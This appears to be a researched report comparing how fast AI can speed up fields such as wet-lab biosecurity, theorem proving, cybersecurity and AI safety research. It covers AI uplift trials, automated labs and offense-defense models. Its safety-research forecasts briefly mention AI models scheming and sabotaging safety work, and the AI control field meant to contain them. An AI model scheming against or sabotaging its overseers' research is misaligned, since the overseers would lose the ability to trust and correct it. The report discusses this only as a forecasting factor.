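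AI has improved quickly at designing molecules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites AlphaProteo, a system that designs binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target as antibodies do. Across seven targets, its binders attached 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods. In another project, a team of AI agents designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for automated laboratories, notes that people still ran the physical experiments that showed the nanobodies worked as binders. A molecule that binds well can still break down in the body, cause side effects or prove too hard to manufacture, and researchers usually have to make and test it to find out.

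Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists for a report published in September 2026. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted over two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey used online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI.

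### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on whether AI helps people in the laboratory comes from studies of misuse. Governments and AI companies want to know whether a chatbot could help an untrained person do dangerous biology, so researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. These studies are also evidence about protective work, because vaccine researchers use many of the same laboratory skills.

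The largest public trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organization Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

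The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions. They worked alone, chose their own materials and taught themselves to use the equipment. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

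The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far from statistically significant. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of completion to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

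Hong and colleagues planned for much higher success rates, 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. In a companion survey, subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted 27% and 12%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants with AI did get somewhat further. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The group with AI was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because completion rates were very low, so it is weaker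 evidence than a comparison planned in advance. The results best fit a modest benefit, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

The trial seems to have reduced disagreement about biological risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of that risk fell within a notably narrower range after they saw the result and one another's forecasts.

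### Knowledge and hands-on skill

AI helped novices much more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported on 57 novices who worked on problems from eight biology tests, for up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it is slightly higher than the ratio of these two percentages.

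On four of the tests, Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who had the internet but no AI. The novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, the novices with AI scored 27.7%, the experts 22.2% and the novices without AI 5.1%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, however, so this wasn't an equal comparison. AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, which suggests that many novices didn't know when to trust the AI.

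Hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge, probably explains much of the contrast with the Active Site trial. It includes keeping a dish free of contamination and noticing that cells look unhealthy. A written answer can describe these skills, but people learn them mainly by watching and practicing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded an image for it to analyze.

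*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that was more encouraging for AI. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on the second attempt, for totals of four and two, although the paper gives the internet-only group's total as three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. In earlier tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button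 on machines that didn't have one.

Bad advice also mattered in the Active Site trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents a new analysis of the trial's chat logs and notebooks by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces and the right way to join them, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the bench work looked like the main obstacle.

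But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people started the lab work with a plan that could have worked. The success rate for the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been unusually careful, in which case the others would have done worse in the lab even with a correct plan. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions, so they think a new trial could find more uplift.

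Some hands-on skills take much longer to learn than others. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that beginners can learn basic techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They conclude that society shouldn't rely on inexperience as a security measure. If they are right, protective research is more likely to run short of people who can work out why an experiment failed than of people who can perform basic techniques.

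### Newer trials

Other trials suggest that AI can help novices more than the Active Site result implies, but the size of the effect is unclear. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone. AISI also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying it out, and the novices' success in the lab is evidence of uplift only if similar people without AI would have done worse.

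In November 2026, the AI company Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3. Ten novices used each model to write a plan for a hypothetical project, without entering a laboratory (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). One Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's combined score, so the comparison depends heavily on one person. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

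Laboratory trials are slow compared with AI development. Companies released four leading models while the Active Site trial was running. A member of its team, writing for METR, puts the cost at $1.9 million and says the work took four people more than a year. The writer proposes running such trials about every six months, with quicker tests for models released in between. Even at that pace, the trial results would often describe models that companies had already replaced.

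### Whether experts gain more

Some critics object that these trials study novices rather than experts. Experts can ask precise questions and recognize wrong answers, and they already have the manual skills that novices lack. An expert who is missing one piece of knowledge can use it as soon as AI provides it. The objection matters especially for protective research, because trained scientists do most of it.

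Some evidence supports this view. In their biosecurity review, Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training to benefit more than complete beginners, and specialists to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. They cite CRISPR-GPT, a system of agents that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols and solving laboratory problems.

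Agents are much less reliable at deciding which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested them on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. Agents received the records that the laboratory had at the time, and their choices were graded on criteria based on what the laboratory did. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, though some of the choices that didn't match the laboratory's may have been reasonable. The agents interpreted earlier results well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. Such hints usually have to come from an expert.

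Experts who use AI agents still have to wait for cells to grow. When experiments take up most of a project, experts therefore gain most from planning that makes some of those experiments unnecessary, but the agents in *LabBench* chose experiments badly.

To measure the effect properly, researchers would need trials with experts at the bench. METR's writer expects such trials to be considerably harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. Experts also differ more from one another than beginners do. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and comparing that expert's two results.

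### Automated laboratories

Robots could do some of the lab work that now needs human hands. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a two-armed robot that grows cell cultures about as well as people do, with AI agents that write instructions and check for mistakes. In three other experiments, an OpenAI model wrote scripts that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA correctly.

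A cloud laboratory lets scientists run experiments without owning the robots. They send an experiment as code to a central facility, where robots and technicians carry it out. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite an AI agent that learned one facility's programming language from the documentation and then ran chemical reactions there from start to finish.

They also report that some robotic systems now approach human throughput in chemical synthesis. A robot that matches a person's pace can still do about four times as much work in a week, because it can run for all 168 hours and a person works about 40. But if each test takes three days and depends on the result of the one before, ten tests take 30 days, however many robots there are.

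Living things limit the pace in other ways too. If cells double once a day, a million of them need almost a week to become 100 million, whether a person or a robot feeds them. Animals need weeks to build up an immune response to a vaccine. Agents may find faster substitutes for some of these tests, such as a two-day measurement that predicts the twenty-day result, but researchers first have to compare each substitute with the slow test it would replace.

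Current robots also can't do many of the experiments that biosecurity needs. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. He added that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues find that hardware has improved more slowly than software, and that most instruments still lack a standard way for programs to control them. They judged that six of the 14 goals their network had set a year earlier were partly achieved and none were fully achieved. Investors expect faster progress. Lila Sciences has raised about half a billion dollars for robotic laboratories, and Periodic Labs has raised $300 million.

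#### Whether the results are right

An automated laboratory can produce many measurements but little evidence. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a changed signal may come from the sample, from an instrument that has drifted or from the measurement itself. The paper compares this to NASA's Perseverance rover, whose average daily distance increased about tenfold with better self-driving software, but driving farther doesn't establish anything about the rocks.

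Ordinary laboratory results are often hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks and notes that scientists regularly face failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. The developers of a well-known automated materials laboratory had to correct their published claim to have made new compounds. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues think human inspection would have caught such errors. As of July 2026, they knew of no AI system that had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without people.

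### From a finished design to an approved drug

Once a drug works in the laboratory, its developers still have to test it on people. They usually begin with a small group to check safety, then look for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit. In Phase 3, they give it to enough patients to find out whether it works.

Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, shows how long this can take even when AI helped find the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, announced that the first Phase 3 patient had received the drug on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, which means late 2029 or 2030. Agents might help recruit patients and prepare documents. But this kind of scarring usually worsens slowly, so doctors have to follow patients for many months to see whether the drug helps.

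Developers can move much faster in an emergency. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorized the vaccine that December. An instant design would have saved less than 1% of those 11 months. Manufacturing and testing took most of the time, even though Moderna did much of this in parallel. The final trial had about 30,000 participants, and researchers had to wait until enough of them had caught the virus to compare the vaccinated group with the others.

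AI could help more by getting better drugs into trials. About nine in ten drugs that begin human testing never win approval. If better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs. Each drug would still take as long, so this would help build a stock of treatments over decades but do less for patients in the first months of a new outbreak.

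### Defenses that work against any pathogen

Some defenses avoid most of this delay because they don't depend on which pathogen is spreading. A filter removes particles according to their size and movement, whatever organism they carry, so engineers can design, test and install it before anyone has seen the pathogen.

A simple formula shows how much cleaner air can help. If the air in a room mixes well and someone releases infectious particles at a steady rate, then after a while

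concentration = particles released per hour / (room volume × air changes per hour)

Suppose ventilation replaces the air in a classroom twice an hour, and portable filters add the equivalent of four more changes. The total rises from two to six, so the concentration of infectious particles falls to a third. The real benefit is somewhat smaller because some particles settle or become harmless on their own, which the formula ignores. People sitting close to the sick person also benefit less, because they breathe in particles before these have mixed into the room's air.

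Masks can protect people at close range. US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted N95 mask reduces the particles a wearer inhales to a tenth. They assume the same of reusable rubber respirators, which governments can store for years. Ultraviolet lamps can inactivate many kinds of airborne microbes. Some newer lamps use wavelengths that may be safe in occupied rooms, but researchers are still studying the lamps' long-term safety and the ozone they produce.

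Early warning can also work without a list of known pathogens. A program can search wastewater data for any genetic sequence whose share keeps growing week after week. Agents can improve the program quickly, but someone has to collect and sequence the samples, and if a city samples once a week, the first sign may reach the program several days late.

Governments can also do some of the work on vaccines in advance by paying for trials of prototype vaccines against the main virus families, keeping factories ready and agreeing on trial plans. A new virus would still require a new vaccine and new tests, but researchers would already know which designs tend to work against related viruses.

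Agents can help with all these defenses by simulating airflow, looking for cheaper filter materials and planning production. The remaining steps are physical, but unlike the follow-up in a clinical trial, many of them go faster with more money. For example, ten factories can make ten times as many masks in a month as one.

Air cleaning and masks do little against diseases that spread through food, water or insects, and they work only if people run the filters and wear the masks. Their effect on infections is also harder to measure than their effect on particles. An agent can simulate a school's airflow overnight, but researchers can find out how many infections the filters prevent only by installing them in some schools and not others, then waiting at least one winter.

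## How the fields compare

A study of air filters in schools takes at least one winter, while the proof checker Lean often checks a proof in seconds. Physical steps explain much of that difference, but fields without physical steps also differ in cost, in how well a program can check their results, and in how soon anyone can use those results.

| Field | Physical steps | Computing cost | Automatic check | Remaining human task | Delay before use |
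|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | None | Under $1 for a contest problem, about $10,000 per open problem solved | A proof checker, often within seconds | Choose what to prove and check that the formal statement matches it | None for the theorem, but people may need months to understand and apply it |
| Formal verification | None for software, measurements for guarantees about the physical world | About $1 per theorem about a small program, more for large libraries | A proof checker for the proof, only partial tests for the specification | Decide what the program should do | Short for a repaired library, longer if owners must replace old software |
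| Interpretability | None | Low with existing tools, thousands of GPU-hours for some new ones | Yes for a specific causal claim, no for a complete explanation | Judge whether an explanation is complete and useful | Short inside an AI company, longer for outsiders who can't see the model's internals |
| Cybersecurity | Few in research, sometimes many in installation | $168 for a median attack on a hardened test network | A working demonstration for a flaw, nothing comparable for its absence | Review repairs and persuade owners to install them | Days for most browsers, months for some industrial equipment |
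| Wet-lab biosecurity | Nearly every central experiment | Low for most experiments | Instruments can score many experiments, but only after the cells have grown | Choose experiments, handle samples and work out why tests fail | 11 months for a Covid-19 vaccine in an emergency, years for most drugs |

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave AI systems a budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems posed by Erdős. The success rate was about 3%, so each solution cost roughly $10,000. Only the newest model solved any of the problems, and 63 remain open.

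*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of verifying small programs. The researchers translated 1,007 programs from coding competitions into Lean, along with expert-reviewed specifications. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per theorem.

In both fields, people still do much of the work that comes before the proof. *Eureka* proved 97% of a set of statements in graduate-level probability when Lean's libraries already defined the concepts, but 72% when definitions were missing. Serbanuta and colleagues could use test cases to validate only 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications, and had an agent review many of the others. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) explains that before a verification tool can start on real software, developers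 have to isolate the piece they want to verify and model the code it depends on.

### Wehner's forecast

Jan Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026) makes a more formal comparison, though only within AI research. It forecasts the order in which AI will make ten research areas progress ten times as fast as today, but gives no dates. Five of the areas mainly improve safety and five mainly improve capabilities.

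Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI should speed up more easily. He combined his own ratings with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own somewhat more weight. The overall score is a weighted average of the seven factors. The table shows the overall score and the two factors with the largest weights.

| Area | Type | Feedback quality | Labor, not compute, limits progress | Overall score |
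|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that turns a model into an agent) | Capabilities | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Data generation and selection | Capabilities | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Post-training (refining a model after its main training) | Capabilities | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
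| AI control (preventing harm even if a model is scheming) | Safety | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Better algorithms for pre-training (a model's main training) | Capabilities | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that may be more capable than its supervisors) | Safety | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

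Four of the five capabilities areas score higher than every safety area. Pre-training is the exception because it needs so much compute. Based on these scores, Wehner expects most capabilities research to speed up tenfold before most safety research does.

#### Feedback quality and compute

Feedback quality means how easily researchers can tell success from failure. Wehner bases this factor partly on Carlsmith's distinction between "number go up" research and conceptual research. It has the same weight as compute but favors capabilities researchers, who usually get clearer feedback. Compute favors safety researchers because they are usually short of labor, which AI can supply, rather than chips.

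The next table averages Wehner's scores for each side. The last column shows how much each factor adds to or subtracts from the lead of capabilities research.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Effect on the capabilities lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Labor, not compute, limits progress | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
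| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Companies' economic incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| All factors | 8.6 | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Wehner's result depends largely on feedback quality. Without that factor, the lead would fall from 1.24 to 0.08. Without the compute factor, it would grow to 3.23. Compute would need more than twice its present weight to reverse the averages. In the forecast's discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wehner said that removing the scheming factor wouldn't change his conclusion. His scores support this, since the lead would still be 0.94.

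#### Caveats and objections

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. He is unsure about the scores and the weights, and the results are sensitive to the weights. Advances in AI might also speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time, which would make their order matter less. The model leaves out how much work can run in parallel, where people slow the process, the effects of partial automation, and researchers moving between areas. He chose the tenfold threshold arbitrarily but thinks any threshold from twofold to thirtyfold would lead to much the same conclusions.

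A reader in the same discussion argues that feedback on capabilities will get worse because, once models do well at most week-long tasks, each test of whether a new method improves them may take a long time. The reader exempts efficiency research, which holds capability constant, and pre-training, which already has a quick measure of progress. The objection applies to scaffolding, data generation and post-training. If the feedback scores of these three fields fell by three points, data generation and post-training would drop below three of the five safety areas.

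*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* points out that even a quick measure can mislead, because capabilities researchers can accidentally train on the test data or choose a benchmark that favors their method. The essay also argues that most safety papers are no harder to judge than papers in other fields, except on the final question of whether the work will make a superintelligent system safe. These points are a good reason to doubt the exact size of Wehner's feedback gap. But the essay accepts that feedback in machine learning may be faster than in most fields, and predicts that capabilities research will gain somewhat more than safety research if models don't get much better at conceptual work.

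### A ranking based on two factors

*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, another 2026 essay, is about which safety fields AI will take over almost completely, assuming AI has superhuman coding and reasoning skills. It gives ten fields scores out of 5 for feedback quality and for AI companies' economic incentive.

| Rank | Field | Feedback quality | Economic incentive |
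|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scalable oversight | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Interpretability | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | AI control | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Deliberately misaligned models for research | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | Emergent misalignment (broad bad behavior that can arise from narrow training) | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | Tests of models' abilities and behavior | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | Technical governance | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | Building organizations and communities | 1 | 2 |
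| 9 | Theoretical alignment | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 1 | 1 |

Interpretability has the highest total, but the essay ranks scalable oversight first because better oversight would help automate everything else. Its author admits that this reasoning may be circular, since researchers may need good oversight before they can safely automate research on oversight. Anthropic also lists scalable oversight among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, which is a reason not to rank it first.

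Both rankings put theory last among the safety fields they share. They differ on interpretability and scalable oversight, which Wehner places third and fourth of his five safety areas, respectively. Wehner's use of more factors explains only a little of this difference. If he had used just feedback quality and economic incentive, with equal weights, AI control and dangerous-capability tests would have tied for first. Scalable oversight would have moved just ahead of interpretability, but both would still have ranked below those two areas.

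Most of the disagreement comes from the scores themselves. The two-factor ranking gives interpretability full marks for feedback because researchers can steer a model and see whether its output changes. Wehner gives it 3.88 out of 10. Both scores are defensible, because a program can check the effect of steering but not whether an explanation of the whole model is complete. The two-factor ranking also rates the incentive to automate scalable oversight at 5 out of 5, compared with Wehner's 4 out of 10.

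The rankings differ in a similar way on model testing. Wehner ranks it first among his safety areas, partly because running tests involves short tasks and a lot of engineering. It comes sixth in the two-factor ranking because inventing a good test takes original ideas.

One reader of the two-factor ranking expects agents to automate all these fields at about the same time because, in their view, agents already know enough about each field and lack only a general ability to do exploratory research. The author replied that agents will learn some research skills earlier than others, so fields that rely on those skills should be automated first. Agents' uneven results so far favor the author's view, but they don't rule out a later jump in general ability.

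### Jones's limit applied to the five fields

Neither ranking gives the size of the speed-up, but Jones gives an upper limit for infinitely productive machines. If θ is −1, people account for two thirds of research spending and they keep a share ρ of today's human tasks, then

limit = (2ρ/3)^(−2)

With a weaker bottleneck (θ = −1/2), the exponent changes from −2 to −3. The table shows both versions for the five fields. The values of ρ are illustrations, not estimates.

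| Field | Illustrative ρ | Limit at θ = −1 | Limit at θ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 0.1 | 225 times | 3,375 times |
| Formal verification, interpretability and cybersecurity | 0.3 | 25 times | 125 times |
| Wet-lab biosecurity | 0.75 | 4 times | 8 times |

The fields rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them are wider with the weaker bottleneck. Theorem proving's limit is about 56 times that of wet-lab biosecurity at θ = −1 and about 420 times at θ = −1/2.

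The limit of 4 is probably too high for laboratories, because better AI won't make incubators and materials infinitely productive. If AI does this for only half of the third of spending that doesn't go to people, one sixth of the original spending remains on equipment and materials, in addition to the half that remains on people. The limit then falls to (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25.

If the remaining tasks are waiting for cells or patients, which money can't shorten, the limit falls further, to 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5. These corrections hardly affect a theorem-proving team, whose equipment is almost all computers.

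### How secure the order is

The most secure rankings are theorem proving in first place and wet-lab biosecurity in last. Wet-lab biosecurity would reach the middle group's limit only if agents and robots took over 70% of the human tasks instead of 25%, and even then the waiting times would remain. Theorem proving also has a measured speed-up, with famous problems now resolved at more than 60 times the earlier rate. At θ = −1, a 60-fold gain is possible only if people keep less than about a fifth of their tasks. This comparison is rough because Jones measures progress per dollar, and spending on the problems has also changed.

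Theorem proving ranks first only when someone has already chosen a useful statement to prove. Otherwise it becomes part of alignment theory, which Wehner ranks last. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) separates these two kinds of work. In March 2026, Africa expected the automation of well-defined mathematics to run 6 to 12 months behind that of experimental AI research. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts less than seven months later, so any lag seems to have been short. Africa expected AI to bring only about a twofold improvement in turning a vague worry about AI into a precise question, with no major change within 18 months.

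The order of the three middle fields depends on judgment. If people still do 20% of the tasks in one of them, its limit at θ = −1 is 56, and if they do 40%, it is 14. Nobody knows the shares well enough to rule out either figure. The order also depends on which results count. Interpretability would rank higher if judged on building detectors for known problems than on showing that a whole model is safe, and formal verification would rank higher if judged on translated programs than on new ones.

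Cybersecurity could rank second by the number of flaws researchers find, but fourth by the number of systems that become safer, because the formula leaves out the time owners take to install patches.

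## Whether uneven automation favors attackers or defenders

Slow installation of patches delays defenders but not attackers, who can use a flaw the day they find it. So if agents speed up the search for flaws equally for both sides, attackers may gain more. How much more depends on how many flaws there are to find and which slow steps each side still has.

### What the balance measures

The offense-defense balance is how much a given effort achieves in attack compared with defense. Researchers who study war often express it as a ratio of spending. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1.

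In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that the ratio of attacker to defender spending needed for a successful attack often changes as both sides spend more. If $3 million is just enough to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, $6 million may not be just enough to defeat one who spends $2 million. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, but a defender with twice the money can wall the whole border. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but not its border with Belgium, and Germany's successful invasion plan depended on this gap.

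Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore ask how the balance changes as both sides invest more. This matters for AI because giving each side better agents has much the same effect as giving it a bigger budget.

### Searching the same set of flaws

Suppose a program has N hidden flaws. An attacker finds A of them and a defender finds D, and each side's finds are random and independent of the other's. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed:

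usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

The table shows what happens in a program with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard. In the last column, owners install only half of the fixes, a case outside Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if owners install every fix | Usable flaws if owners install half the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
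| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

When attackers and defenders both do little searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort by both mostly gives the attacker new ways in. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has usually fixed what the attacker finds, and further effort helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and conclude that better automated tools would tend to help attackers first and defenders later, if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

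The last column shows how much this conclusion depends on owners installing the fixes. If they install only half, attackers keep gaining until both sides have found every flaw, and half the flaws are still usable at the end.

The model assumes that attackers and defenders search independently, which makes it too pessimistic about defense. Two people may look for flaws in very different ways, but two copies of the same agent probably find many of the same ones. If each side finds five of ten flaws, the attacker has 2.5 usable flaws on average when the searches are independent, but none when both sides find the same five. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to overlap more than people do, which might cancel the attackers' early advantage. But the overlap protects only defenders who run the agent and install the repairs before the attacker attacks.

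When both sides put in more effort, defenders don't always benefit. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 80% of the interceptors hit, two of ten missiles get through, or 20 of a hundred. Software defenders can run out of flaws to fix, but a ship can't launch enough interceptors to cover the whole sky. Phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords, may be more like missile defense, because attackers can always write another message.

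### When one side speeds up more

Jones's model of research gives a rough idea of what happens when agents automate the two sides unevenly. Suppose agents become infinitely productive and people keep 10% of attackers' human tasks but 25% of defenders'. With θ at −1 and two thirds of spending going to people, the limits on the speed-up are

- attackers: (2/3 × 0.10)^(−2) = 225
- defenders: (2/3 × 0.25)^(−2) = 36

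Attackers could gain 6.25 times as much as defenders, even though both would become far more productive. This ratio is the square of 0.25/0.10, where people keep 25% of defenders' tasks and 10% of attackers', so it depends on the relative size of the two shares. It would be the same if people kept 5% of defenders' tasks and 2% of attackers'.

If neither side can use its savings to speed up the remaining tasks, the limits fall to 15 and 6, and their ratio falls to 2.5. These limits also assume perfect agents, and the gap is smaller with good but imperfect ones.

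Attackers' lead in speed matters more when a system has few flaws. Suppose each side would find one flaw a year without AI, so with AI attackers find 225 and defenders find 36. In a system with 1,000 flaws, attackers can use about 217, the ones they find and defenders don't. If defenders caught up, attackers could still use 174, only a fifth fewer. In a system with 100 flaws, attackers find them all and can use the 64 that defenders miss. If defenders caught up, attackers could use none.

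### Attacks on software

Sophisticated cyberattacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of work, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. CNAS thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Nearly all of this skilled labor is done on computers, so agents could take over most of it. Defenders also need maintainers to approve repairs and owners to install them, and agents can't do either for them. The assumption that people keep a larger share of defenders' tasks than of attackers' is therefore plausible for software.

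Defenders have advantages that a count of tasks leaves out. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) notes that defenders design their own networks, can watch what happens on them and can put several barriers in an attacker's way. The study's summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, adds that defenders can impose delays. For example, a bank can hold every large transfer to a new account for a day. Better AI can't shorten that wait, so even if an agent breaks in within minutes, the bank's staff have a day to notice.

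### Biological attacks

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that a cyberattack needs only a computer, while making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory. The need for lab work therefore protects the public, though it also slows vaccine research. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it.

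But defenders have even more physical steps, because a vaccine or drug also has to be tested in people and manufactured. Suppose physical work takes 60% of the time in an attacker's project and 90% in a vaccine developer's (both figures are invented). If AI made everything else instant, the attacker would work 1.7 times as fast and the vaccine developer 1.1 times. Attackers would still gain more than defenders, but far less than they could in software.

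Automated laboratories could widen this gap. Suppose robots halve the time laboratory work takes, and this work makes up all of the attacker's physical steps but only a ninth of the vaccine developer's. The attacker would then work 3.3 times as fast as before AI, but the developer only 1.2 times as fast, because robots can't speed up clinical trials.

This calculation assumes that attackers can use such labs as freely as defenders. Vaccine researchers can use them openly, with public money and at several sites at once, whereas an attacker has to hide the purpose of the work from the operator and suppliers. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black expect automated wet labs to help sophisticated attackers explore dangerous designs much faster. They recommend checks at the points where digital work becomes physical, such as screening orders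 for synthetic DNA and overseeing cloud labs. If these checks work well, automated labs could help defenders more than attackers.

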